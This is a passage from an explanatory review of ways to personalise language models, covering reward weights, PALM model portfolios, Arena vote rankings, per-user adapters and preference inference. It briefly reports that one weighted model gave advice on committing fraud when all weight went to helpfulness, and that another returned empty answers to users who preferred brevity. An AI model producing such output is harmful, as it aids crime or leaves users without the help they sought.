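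On one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, prompts averaged about 3.1 and the three steering methods between 1.1 and 2.6. Steering did nearly as well as prompts on broad targets, where the best steering method scored 2.9. On literal targets, the best steering method fell to 1.7 and the other two to almost zero, while prompts stayed at around 3. Literal targets favour prompts, since a prompt can name the word. Even so, steering seems better suited to giving a model a general manner than to meeting a precise request.

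Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer an explanation in *Steer Like the LLM*. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and the usual steering methods don't reproduce this pattern. They trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's changes, with a different strength for each token. This method did better than earlier steering methods and compared well with prompts on two of their three benchmarks.

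### What can't a set of weights express?

Users can only weight qualities that a developer chose to train or measure, so none of the systems tested by Jang, He, Lin or Zheng and their colleagues would have fully covered even the modest example profile. Jang and colleagues offered concision but not caution. The systems of He and Lin and their colleagues could vary harmlessness, which is related to caution, but not concision. VISPA's 31 values include security and the avoidance of uncertainty, but none concerns length. A developer could add the missing qualities to any of these systems, but a user couldn't.

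*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the user name one objective as the most important instead of setting weights. That is easier to understand, but the user still has to pick from the developer's list of objectives.

Free text gives users more freedom because they could describe a quality that no developer had thought of. *REAR* (2026) shows that a system can use a written preference without relying only on the prompt. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model is to write that answer when the prompt includes the preference. The method still depends on the model understanding the description, and the preference will have little effect on the score if it barely changes the model's probabilities.

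A weighted sum also can't express a rule that the model must never break. Suppose the user in the example takes insulin, so a warning about fasting is essential. The two-sentence answer beats the one-line yes by 0.74 to 0.70. If the warning needed a few more words and the brevity score fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the total would drop to 0.67, the one-line yes would win, and she wouldn't get the warning.

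A higher weight on caution would make this warning more likely, but it would also add caution to answers about recipes and train times. It would still not guarantee the warning, because the RLHF formula can make an answer that breaks the rule very unlikely but never impossible.

Weights can also remove a protection entirely. Lin and colleagues' system gave advice on committing fraud when they put all the weight on helpfulness and none on harmlessness, but it refused when they reversed the weights.

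The targets in Multi-Objective Control don't solve this either, because they apply to average scores. A model can meet an average target for caution by giving many warnings about recipes and none about insulin. Enforcing a rule takes a separate mechanism, such as a check that rejects any answer that breaks the rule. A prompt can at least state the rule, though the model may not always follow it.

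### Which method suits which developer?

Training one model to read the profile looks like the best choice for a developer who controls the model and knows which qualities to offer. It needs one training run, adds little computation to each answer and lets users vary the weight of each quality. The human judges in the 2023 comparison preferred a model of this kind to merged models, and the 2026 results support the same conclusion, although reward models produced those scores. Merging suits a developer who often adds new qualities and can accept less predictable mixtures. A small guide makes sense for somebody who can run a large open model but can't afford to train it.

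A company that builds on another developer's closed model usually has to rely on prompts, unless that developer sells a training service. Individual users are in the same position, which helps explain why custom instructions are the main way for users to tell today's assistants their values.

| Method | Training cost | Cost per answer | Profiles users can choose | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
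| One run per profile | A full run for every profile | One model | Only those the developer trained | Parameters, for training |
| Merging | One run per quality, or two per two-way dimension | One model | Any weights on the trained qualities, with uneven results | Parameters of all the models, which must share a starting point |
| One model that reads the profile | One run, repeated to add a quality | One model | Any weights or settings for the trained qualities | Parameters for training, none afterwards |
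| Combining models token by token | One run per quality, or one for a small guide | Every model, or the main model plus the guide | Any weights on the trained qualities | Next-token probabilities and matching tokens |
| Prompts | None | One model, with a slightly longer input | Anything users can describe, as far as the model follows it | None |
| Activation steering | Example pairs for each quality, and little or no training | About one model, or several drafts with VISPA | Qualities for which someone has found a direction | Activations inside the model |

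## How many variants are needed, and what does it cost to run them?

A model that reads reward weights can offer a different variant for every possible profile, such as 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for caution. Providers still have reasons to offer only a few variants. If each variant is a separate model, they have to train and store all of them, and they need to test even variants that take no extra work to make. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, ask how few variants are enough. They look for a portfolio, a small set of variants that contains a good enough option for every profile.

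Their definition of "good enough" uses the same weighted score as the training methods, including the drift penalty. Write $J_w(\pi)$ for a policy's score with weights $w$, and $\mathrm{opt}_w$ for the highest score that any policy can reach with those weights. A set of policies is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every possible $w$, it contains some policy π with

$$J_w(\pi) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_w - \delta.$$

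A user may therefore lose a share ε of her best possible score, plus a fixed amount δ. In the fasting example, her best answer was the two-sentence one, which scored 0.74. A portfolio with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02 must offer her a variant that scores at least 0.95 × 0.74 − 0.02 = 0.683. The one-line yes scores 0.70, only 0.04 below her best, so a variant that always gave it would qualify even though it leaves out the warning.

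### How PALM builds a portfolio

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), lays out a grid of candidate weights, trains models for as few of them as possible, and then discards the models it doesn't need.

PALM spaces most of its grid by ratio rather than evenly, so each step multiplies a weight by a fixed factor. This is because raising a weight from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles how much a quality counts, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 changes little. Once a weight is very small, PALM stops making fine distinctions. One grid in the experiments had 13 points for two qualities. The less important quality could count 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 or 1 times as much as the other. If brevity matters more, it gets 100%, 83%, 78%, 72%, 65%, 57% or 50% of the weight, and the other six points swap the two qualities' weights. The example user, at 70%, is close to the point at 72%.

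Training a model for every grid point would give a portfolio with a guarantee, but each point could require an expensive training run. The second stage, lazy search, avoids some of these runs by proving that existing models are good enough. It relies on the fact that if one profile is a mixture of two others, its best possible score can't exceed the same mixture of their best possible scores. This is because any policy's score for the mixed profile is the same mixture of its scores for the other two, and neither of those scores can exceed the best possible score for its profile.

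Suppose the developer has trained one model for brevity alone and one for caution alone. Ignoring the drift penalty, each scores 1.0 for its own profile. No model can then score above 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.0 for the example user. Her best existing option, the one-line yes, scores 0.70. With a tolerance of 10%, a score of at least 0.90 is needed to guarantee that she has a good option, so PALM keeps searching.

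PALM next trains a model at the point on the 13-point grid where the possible shortfall is largest, which is equal weights. That model learns to give the two-sentence answer and scores 0.70 for its own profile. The example user's weights are 40% of the way from equal weights to brevity alone, so her best possible score is now at most 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.82. The new model scores 0.74 for her, just above the required 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738, so PALM doesn't need to train a model for her profile.

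The last stage, pruning, removes models that have become redundant. PALM keeps the model that is good enough for the most grid points, then the one that covers the most remaining points, and continues until the kept models cover the whole grid.

### The worst case

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on how large the portfolio can get. Let $d$ be the number of qualities, μ the proportional tolerance that PALM divides among its stages, and α the weight below which the grid stops making fine distinctions. Then

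$$|P| \;\le\; d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}.$$

With μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the bracket is 2 + 20 × 2.303, or about 48. The limit is therefore about 96 variants for two qualities, about 6,900 for three, and more than $10^{31}$ for nineteen.

Those portfolios wouldn't even be very good. The theorem allows ε to reach 2μ, which is 0.6 here, so a user might get only 40% of her best score. It also allows a fixed loss of up to

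$$\delta \;\le\; 3d\alpha R_{\max} + 2\mu f_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward that a policy can collect across all the qualities and $f_{\max}$ is the largest drift penalty. In the fasting example, the two-sentence answer has the largest total, 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Even with no penalty, the allowed fixed loss is 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, more than the 0.74 that the user could get at best. With these settings the theorem guarantees her nothing.

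A useful guarantee requires tighter settings. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, she would be guaranteed a score of about 0.58, but the limit rises to about 1,100 variants for two qualities and more than 900,000 for three.

The formula overestimates for two reasons. For two qualities at μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, it gives 96 grid points when there are only 53. More importantly, it leaves out any savings from lazy search and pruning. Those savings depend on how many different behaviours the models have, which no formula based on the weights alone can predict.

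### How many variants the experiments needed

Kim and colleagues tried PALM on four tasks, using small models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the worst loss, meaning the largest share of the best achievable score that any of the tested profiles lost by having to use the portfolio. The table gives the largest portfolio for each task and compares it with the same number of variants at evenly spaced weights:

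| Qualities that users could weight | Points on the grid | Models trained or settings tried | Variants kept | Worst loss | Worst loss, evenly spaced variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity and helpfulness on maths problems | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 61 | 14 | 6 | Under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Four qualities from HelpSteer, a set of prompts and ratings | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

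Three to six variants were enough to keep losses small on all four tasks, and most of the improvement came from the first few. With one model for everybody, the worst-served profile on helpfulness and harmlessness lost 44% of its best score. A second variant cut this to 5.4% and a third to 1.6%. On HelpSteer the worst loss fell more slowly, from 17.6% with two variants to 6.8% with five. Randomly chosen weights did far worse, with a worst loss of 41% for five variants on HelpSteer.

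PALM uses extra training to produce a smaller set of models. On HelpSteer, it trained 11 or 12 models and kept five, whereas the evenly spaced portfolio took only five runs. To check that PALM's advantage didn't come just from the extra runs, the team applied the same search and pruning to evenly spaced grids, with a similar amount of training. The results were generally somewhat worse than PALM's.

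The percentages depend on where each scale puts zero. On HelpSteer, the team set zero at roughly the starting model's average, so a loss of 6.8% means the user misses 6.8% of the improvement that training could have given her. On helpfulness and harmlessness, zero was the lowest score among a set of reference policies, which makes the loss from a poor match look large. The percentages also vary by chance, and the worst loss for three variants ranged from 11.7% to 19.2% when the team repeated the HelpSteer training with different random seeds.

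All these scores come from reward models or automatic checks, and the team tested only 20 to 200 profiles per task. They also tuned the tolerances without enforcing every condition of the theorem, so the small losses were measured on these tasks but are not guaranteed on others.

For the two tasks that involve harmlessness, the variants were settings for Shi and colleagues' token-by-token method, not separately trained models. Trying another setting takes little compute, but Kim and colleagues point out that a short list is still useful because a provider can inspect it and offer it as presets to people who can't put numbers on their preferences.

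Weights can be a poor guide to how a variant behaves. In one example, the system was asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. With all the weight on one of the two qualities, it answered that it depends on your perspective. With all the weight on the other, it answered that it isn't wrong. An evenly spaced portfolio of three adds the setting halfway between, which gave almost the same answer as one of the extremes, with a few garbled tokens. PALM instead picked weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, and this variant answered that killing animals for fun is generally considered wrong, which none of the evenly spaced variants did.

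### Can four qualities stand in for nineteen?

Real users care about more than two or three qualities, and the number of possible profiles grows rapidly as qualities are added. But reward scores for different qualities often rise and fall together. For example, if coherent answers also tend to score well for correctness, a portfolio that covers one quality will partly cover the other.

Kim and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer with a reward model that gives 19 scores. They scored 2,000 answers from the starting model, then compared all 2,380 ways of choosing four scores from a pool of 17 and took the set with the least overlap. The four were coherence, safety, code readability and a score named Prometheus. They built portfolios for these four alone and tested them on profiles that could put weight on any of the 19.

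With two variants, the worst loss rose from 17.6% to 20.6%, and with three, it rose from 14.2% to 16.7%. These increases are modest given that fifteen qualities were ignored. But half of the 100 test profiles put weight only on the original four qualities, and most of the others spread their weight widely over all nineteen, so few resembled a person with one strong preference that the four scores don't measure. The team had also excluded the scores for verbosity and complexity from the pool before choosing. Such a portfolio might poorly serve the example user, who cares mostly about brevity.

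Five variants that cover the trade-offs between coherence and safety may also miss much of the range of people's moral views.

### What 89,000 votes reveal

PALM tries to serve every possible profile, including profiles that nobody has. A provider might prefer to know how many variants would satisfy most of its actual users. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) study this question in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, using votes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. Their data contain 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, in 116 languages, on 52 models dating from July 2024 to July 2025.

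Arena turns such votes into a single ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. Moondra and colleagues argue that this ranking represents few of the voters. It gave the winning model at least a 70% chance of winning in only about one vote in ten. Many votes also cancel out, because one person prefers model A to model B and another prefers B to A. Moondra and colleagues give the share as nearly two-thirds in the abstract and 72.28% in the introduction, and don't explain the difference.

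Under either figure, one model in a typical pair can still have a fairly clear majority. If 64 people prefer A and 36 prefer B, then 36 votes on each side cancel, which is 72% of the total. With a split of 67 to 33, about two-thirds of the votes cancel.

To find out whether several rankings would do better, the team fitted 388 more, each to the votes in one language, language family or type of task, or in a combination such as coding questions in German. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a high enough chance of winning, apparently 65% in this comparison. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five clusters of preferences.

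That conclusion doesn't follow, because a single vote is very easy to cover. Any confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, since one of them must predict the winner, even if neither describes anybody's taste. An arbitrary ranking has an even chance of placing a vote's winner above the loser, so the chance that at least one of five such rankings does so is $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 97%. If those rankings are confident enough, they will cover nearly as many votes as the team's five did.

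Rankings fitted to a few dozen votes tend to be confident, because a model that wins all of its few contests gets an extreme score. The team accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, and used the same votes to choose the portfolio and to score it. At the 65% threshold, one of its methods picked the rankings for Thai, creativity in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. These are unlikely to be the five main tastes among speakers of 116 languages. A fairer test would assign each vote to a ranking in advance, by language or task, and use only votes that weren't used to fit the rankings.

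Moondra and colleagues also chose sets of models rather than rankings, which is closer to what a model hub needs. Here a model covers a vote if it has an estimated chance of at least 80% of pleasing the voter as much as the answer they picked. They compared two ways of choosing the set with simply taking the top of the overall ranking:

| Models on the menu | Top of the overall ranking | Chosen by integer programming | Chosen greedily |
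|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 16.2% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 26.9% | 46.8% |
| 6 | 20.9% | 39.3% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 51.9% | 73.5% |

Six models chosen to complement one another covered about two or three times as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking. The top three were a poor set to choose from, perhaps because two of them were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the team seems to have measured coverage differently for the ranking and for the complementary set, which was chosen by integer programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the first model in both, yet it covers 10.6% of votes in the ranking and 16.2% in the complementary set. Some of the advantage must therefore come from this difference in measurement. The estimates are also extrapolations, since each voter saw only two of the 52 models.

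We can't tell from these data how many sets of values a menu should offer. Arena doesn't identify its voters, so the team counts each vote as a separate user, although one person may have voted many times. If somebody prefers Claude for code and Gemini for poems, the team counts them as two people who disagree.

The votes differ most consistently by language. Grouping them by language produced much more decisive rankings than grouping them at random or by the hour. Grok-4, which was among the top five overall, ranked last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. This is most likely because some models write certain languages better than others do. A hub should account for this, and could suggest models based on the language of the prompt. But if an Arabic speaker avoids Grok-4 because its Arabic is poor, that choice doesn't show how honest, loyal or cautious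 they want a model to be.

### One variant for every user

If nobody knows how many variants are enough, a provider could avoid the question by giving each user their own variant. Adapters make this affordable, while separate copies of the whole model would be too expensive. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand copies would take 14 TB.

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers that transform the model's activations. Suppose one of them, $W$, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual kind of adapter, leaves $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

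$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

Here $x$ is the input and $h$ the output. At rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. The developer trains only their 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, 0.8% as many as in the full matrix. $A$ reduces the input to 16 numbers before $B$ expands it to 4,096, so the adapter can change the output in at most 16 independent directions.

The formula also shows how one machine can serve many users at once. Most of the computation is in $Wx$, which uses the same matrix for everybody, so the machine can compute it for a whole batch of requests together. Only the small correction $BAx$ uses different matrices for different users. Two serving systems from 2023, S-LoRA and Punica, put requests for different adapters in the same batch and use specially written routines to apply each user's $A$ and $B$ to that user's request. S-LoRA keeps all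 the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the graphics card only those that current requests need. Separately trained full models can't share computation in this way, and a rarely chosen one still occupies a machine while it waits for requests.

A typical private adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has 4.19 million parameters in total and takes up about 8.4 MB. Storing one for each of ChatGPT's 800 million users would take 6.7 petabytes, which a company with that many users could manage. Training 800 million adapters, and retraining them whenever people's preferences change, would be much harder. The provider would also have to train them all again for each new base model, because an adapter is a set of corrections to one model's parameters and doesn't work on another's.

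### Does an adapter have to be trained for each person?

One way to avoid the training is to have a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network, generate the adapter. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2025) describes such a method, called Profile-to-PEFT (P2P). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

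P2P starts with a text about the user, usually a summary of their history and the two past interactions most relevant to the current request. A separate model converts this text into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork combines the list with a label for each position in the language model and generates the matrices $A$ and $B$ for that position. To train the hypernetwork, the team repeatedly used it to generate adapters from users' earlier behaviour, tested the adapters on what the same users did later, and adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce the errors. Once trained, it can generate an adapter in a single step for a user who was not in the training data. Tan and colleagues report that this is 33 times faster at deployment than training an adapter for each user.

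The hypernetwork can also generate an adapter from an existing text profile. A user could in principle write or correct her profile and get a new adapter immediately. If the adapter were trained on her history, she would have to change the history instead.

It is less clear whether P2P matches the quality of individually trained adapters. Tan and colleagues compared the two on ten tasks, including predicting how a user would tag a film and rewriting tweets in a user's style. P2P averaged 58.0% accuracy on the classification tasks, against 56.8% for individual adapters. On the writing tasks, its average score for overlap with what the user wrote was 0.244, against 0.221. But P2P was better on only five of the ten tasks, and nearly all of its lead in writing came from the tweet task.

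Putting the user's full history in the prompt did about as well as P2P on classification, at 57.5%, but took 462 milliseconds per request, compared with 40 for P2P. For a user with a long history, using an adapter can therefore be faster than putting the history in the prompt.

The variety of people in the training data mattered more than their number. When the team drew training users from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10, the score for classifying unusual users' items rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Adding more people from the same clusters hardly helped. A provider that trained a hypernetwork mostly on typical users would serve unusual users worse, although they have the most to gain from their own variant.

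In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for many users and looked for directions of change that the adapters had in common. Just 32 directions, learned from one group of users, accounted for 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while the same number of random directions accounted for less than 1%. Storing a full adapter for every user therefore duplicates much of the same information.

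Their alternative, LINEUP, stores the common part once, in a bank of 32 small shared adapters. The user's history determines which adapters are candidates, and each new request activates four of them in suitable proportions. A final correction depends on eight numbers specific to the user. These are the only values LINEUP trains for a new user, and at two bytes each they take up 16 bytes.

| Method | Values trained per user | Storage for 1,024 users, including shared parts |
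|---|---|---|
| Private adapter | 4.19 million | 8.60 GB |
| LINEUP | 8 | 151 MB |

At 16 bytes per user, the personal numbers for 800 million users would take up 12.8 GB, less than a single copy of a 7-billion-parameter model. The provider also has to store more than those 16 bytes, because LINEUP needs each user's history, or at least a summary of it, to choose among the shared adapters. That history or summary can reveal far more about a person than the eight numbers.

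LINEUP had the best average result on all 12 measures across six tasks from LaMP, the benchmark that Gârbacea cited. On tagging films, it reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for private adapters and 47.0% for a model with no personalisation. Its accuracy in classifying news articles was 80.6% with a single item of history and 82.2% with the full history. When Sui and colleagues removed the eight personal numbers, accuracy on films fell only to 63.4%, but when they chose candidates at random instead of by history, it fell to 49.7%. Most of the benefit thus came from finding the right shared parts, much as one would expect from a well-chosen portfolio.

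The two studies' results for P2P conflict. In Sui and colleagues' tests, it did worse than private adapters on five of six tasks, but Tan and colleagues found it better on average. The teams used different base models, which may explain some of the difference, but each team also found its own method to be the best. An independent comparison on current models would be more convincing, since LINEUP's results come from Llama 2, released in 2023.

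So sharing most of the parameters doesn't seem to reduce quality on these benchmarks. But the benchmarks measure how well a model predicts what a person would write or which label they would pick, not how well it acts on values the person has chosen.

### The cost of testing

Adapters make variants cheap to train, store and serve, but not to test. Kim and colleagues observe that evaluating each candidate can be expensive, for example when it involves human review or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Every added variant increases that cost, however few parameters it has.

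Suppose that a careful review means reading 1,000 answers at three minutes each, or 50 hours of work. The amount is invented, but the proportions don't depend on it:

| Menu | Variants | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| A portfolio the size of PALM's on HelpSteer | 5 | 250 |
| PALM's worst case for two qualities, at μ = 0.3 and α = 0.1 | 96 | 4,800 |
| ChatGPT's base styles with its four finer controls | 567 | 28,350 |
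| One variant for each of 800 million users | 800 million | 40 billion |

The provider has to repeat the work whenever the base model changes, which for ChatGPT has lately been every few months. If the variants share parameters, the provider may have to retest the others after changing one, as the spread of OpenAI's goblins showed.

Automated graders can read far more answers than people can, and a provider with millions of variants could check a random sample of them. Sampling works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. If one variant in a thousand gave dangerous medical advice, a provider would have to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including even one of them. Among 800 million users, that fault would affect 800,000 people. Finding one bad variant would not identify the others unless they shared a cause the provider could trace.

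Sui and colleagues suggest that LINEUP's split between shared and personal parts could help with targeted auditing. An auditor could examine the 32 shared adapters one by one, but each request activates four of them. There are 35,960 ways to choose four from 32, before counting the proportions in which they are mixed or the user's own numbers. Parts that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination, for the same reason that merged models can behave unpredictably.

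The same difficulty applies to a single model that takes reward weights as input. It may cost no more to run at 0.7 and 0.3 than at 0.5 and 0.5, but a test at one setting is only indirect evidence about the other, as the answers about the rabbits showed. A developer could offer only a few tested settings as presets, even though the model accepts any weights. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, most users lost little with a well-chosen handful, as measured by the reward models' scores. Users with preferences those scores don't measure would still have to ask for what they want in a prompt, and nobody will have tested the result.

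## How can a user find the model that fits?

PALM guarantees only that a good option is on the menu, which doesn't help a user who can't find it. In the fasting example, the user mostly wants brevity, so a two-sentence answer scores 0.74 for her and a page of risks scores only 0.37. To find the right variant, she needs either labels that describe each variant well or a provider that works out what she wants and suggests one.

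### What should a label disclose?

Many developers publish a model card, a short document about a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. It helps a company decide whether a model can do a job, but it usually contains little about the preferences the developer trained into it. Some researchers have proposed a format that would cover more of this, called Reward Reports, for systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers would record what they trained the system to optimise, why they chose that goal and how they changed it after release. Engineers and auditors could use such a report, but a user choosing among five presets needs something she can read in a minute.

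A label could also describe the people who compared the answers. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, complained that some developers gave full details of their raters while others gave almost none. In one OpenAI project, five contractors had supplied half the data, and in one Anthropic project, about 20 workers had supplied 80%. Kirk and colleagues call this implicit personalisation, because the model already suits a particular group that its users never chose. A user who read such a label would know who the raters were, but would still not know which kinds of answers they preferred.

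Reward weights look like a more precise label. But Kim and colleagues warn that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may be surprised by how a model with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 behaves. The fasting example shows how this can happen. If we ignore the drift penalty, the best answer changes with the weight on brevity as follows:

| Weight on brevity | Best answer |
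|---|---|
| Below about 0.36 | A page of risks |
| From about 0.36 to 0.75 | Two sentences, one on who should not fast |
| Above 0.75 | A one-line yes |

Variants with brevity weights of 0.4 and 0.7 would give this user the same answer, but raising the weight from 0.74 to 0.76 would remove the warning. The weights determine how much each quality counts in training, which is different from how much of it the finished model shows.

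Kim and colleagues suggest that providers evaluate variants through example responses and reward profiles, which list a variant's average score on each quality. Both would also make good labels. "Brevity 0.8, caution 0.6" describes the two-sentence answer better than the weights do, but a user can't tell from an average which questions will get a warning. Users can see this from sample answers if the provider shows how every variant answers the same questions.

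Those questions should include some where values conflict, such as whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses. The provider should show several answers to each question, since a model may answer differently each time. A hub could also let users type their own questions and read the variants' answers side by side, with the names hidden. Users could then choose without knowing any of the theory, and the provider would learn something about them from their choices.

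### Questionnaires, free text and comparisons

A provider has to learn a user's profile before it can suggest a variant. A single question can establish whether someone likes short answers. Values are harder to ask about, because most people would say they care about both honesty and loyalty, and the advice depends on which they put first.

Psychologists measure people's values with questionnaires. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, based on the work of Shalom Schwartz, describes people in short statements such as "It is important to them to care for nature", and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. The full version has 57 statements, three for each of 19 values. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating, because some people give higher ratings overall without having different priorities. A 5 for nature shows a strong preference if the person's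 average is 3, but a weak one if it is 4.5.

A questionnaire gives numbers that a provider can compare across people, but the answers depend on how people read the questions. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, interviewed 20 people about their answers. One had hesitated to agree that she wanted a "secure and stable" country because she thought it might make her sound like a Republican. Another said that Koreans tend to pick middle answers. Two others found that they had misread some questions.

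Free text can cover more than a questionnaire, but people leave out whatever they don't notice about themselves or don't think to mention. Asking users to choose between two answers avoids this problem because they can prefer one without being able to explain why, but each choice provides little information about their preferences.

### How can a provider serve someone it knows nothing about?

A provider can't learn a user's preferences from comparisons until the user has made some. Recommender systems have the same difficulty, known as the cold-start problem. For example, a bookshop can't base its suggestions to a new customer on past purchases. The provider could ask a new user many questions, but answering them takes effort, which Kirk and colleagues list among the risks of personalisation, calling it "a form of extractive volunteer labour". Several methods therefore try to infer a user's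 profile from a few choices by using what the provider has learned from other people.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give each user an embedding, a set of numbers that the language model takes as input before the prompt. The embedding has a part shared by all users and a personal part, and the model learns both from people's comparisons of responses during training. For a new user who hasn't written a description, the model uses only the shared part, so it responds much as a model trained with ordinary RLHF would. If they write a description, the model uses that too. But their first few comparisons won't help until the provider trains a personal part for them.

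In one of their experiments, Li and colleagues simulated preferences about length. They took summaries that ten people had compared and relabelled the data so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model gave those three people empty answers. The researchers count this as a success, because the Bradley–Terry formula implies that an empty answer is best for someone who always prefers the shorter one. The result is also a warning about inferring profiles from comparisons, which can show that a person prefers shorter answers but may not show how short is too short.

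Li and colleagues also used the 75-country PRISM study, which collected 8,011 conversations between participants and language models, along with participants' backgrounds, written preferences and feedback on the answers. They trained one model that used the written information and others that also learned embeddings from participants' choices. GPT-4o then judged pairs of answers in the role of each participant. The models with embeddings won or tied in 62–66% of 76 comparisons.

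This suggests that people's choices reveal tastes they leave out of their own descriptions. The embeddings could add something personal only because PRISM's participants liked different answers. But counting ties as wins inflates the figure, and with 76 comparisons the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. A version that used embeddings without written information scored 51% on these comparisons and 65% on a larger set from 70 people.

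The model did about as well when it described each participant as a mixture of 10 types (62%) or 100 types (66%) as when it learned a separate profile for everyone (64%). These scores differ by one to three answers. That is encouraging for short menus, but the test was so small that it could easily have missed a real difference.

### Inferring a taste from two to eight answers

Variational preference learning, a method from Poddar and colleagues, can use a new user's first comparisons without any further training. A network called an encoder turns a few of that person's comparisons into a probability distribution over possible tastes, each represented by a list of numbers. The reward model takes one of these lists as an extra input when it scores an answer.

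Poddar and colleagues train the two networks together to predict other choices by the same person. They also penalise the encoder when its output moves away from a standard starting distribution, which keeps its estimate uncertain until the choices justify a more precise one. They compare the procedure to a known set of survey questions, with each new user answering between two and eight of them.

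They tested it on simulated users who each judged answers by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly:

| Simulated users | Model used | One reward model for everybody | Taste inferred for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.7% |
| Two | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

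The shared reward model does no better than chance with two users largely because the team removed the comparisons on which the users agreed. The drop in the gain with GPT-2, from 25 percentage points with two users to 8 with four, is more informative. Real people differ in many more than four ways, and few judge every answer by a single quality. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to build these datasets because realistic ones didn't yet exist at scale.

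Another approach, reward factorisation, assumes that everybody's taste is a mixture of a few basic ones. As Kim and colleagues describe it, developers first learn several basic reward models from many people's comparisons, then estimate one weight per model for each new user. If $r_1$ to $r_K$ are the basic rewards and $w_1$ to $w_K$ the user's weights, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,[\,r_k(A) - r_k(B)\,]\Big).$$

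The basic rewards are already known, so if there are five, a user's choices only have to determine five weights. The method will still fail for a user whose preferences can't be expressed as a mixture of those rewards.

### A case with two profiles

Suppose a provider has two model variants, one for people who give brevity a weight of 0.8 and caution 0.2, and one for people with the reverse weights. At first, it considers a new user equally likely to fit either profile. It shows the user two answers, A and B. Answer A scores 2 points higher than B for brevity and 2 points lower for caution.

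For a user with the brief profile, A leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 77% chance of choosing A. For a user with the cautious profile, A trails by 1.2 points, and the chance is 23%. If the user chooses A, the odds that they have the brief profile become 0.77 to 0.23, or 77%. Each further choice of A multiplies the odds by about 3.3. After three choices of A, the odds are about 37 to 1, or 97%.

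Three questions often give a less clear result. Someone with the brief profile picks the brief answer all three times only 45% of the time. If she picks it twice and the cautious answer once, the cautious choice cancels one of the brief ones, and the provider is back at 77% confidence. If the provider follows the majority of her three choices, it gives her the right variant 86% of the time.

The choice of questions also affects how much the provider learns. If A had been 1 point better on both qualities, people with either profile would have had a 73% chance of choosing it, so the provider would have learned nothing from the answer about which profile the user has. Poddar and colleagues' system looks for the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulated navigation and robotics tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. They suggest it could also work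 for language models, but did not test this.

The figure of 97% allows for some inconsistency, because the Bradley–Terry formula lets people sometimes choose the answer they like less. It doesn't allow for careless clicking or for moods. Suppose that one answer in five is a random click. Or suppose that on one day in five people answer as if they had the other profile, perhaps because they are in a hurry or worried about their health. Three choices of A then mean less:

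| What the provider assumes | Probability of the brief profile after three choices of A |
|---|---|
| Only the formula's own inconsistency | 97% |
| One answer in five is a random click | 94% |
| Moods, with all three questions on one day | 78% |
| Moods, with the questions on three separate days | 88% |

A few more questions make up for random clicks, but a mood affects every answer given that day, so asking more questions on the same day can't raise the probability above 80%. A provider that asks ten questions when someone signs up may therefore be very confident in a profile that reflects the user's mood that day. Asking one question a week would take longer but reduce this risk.

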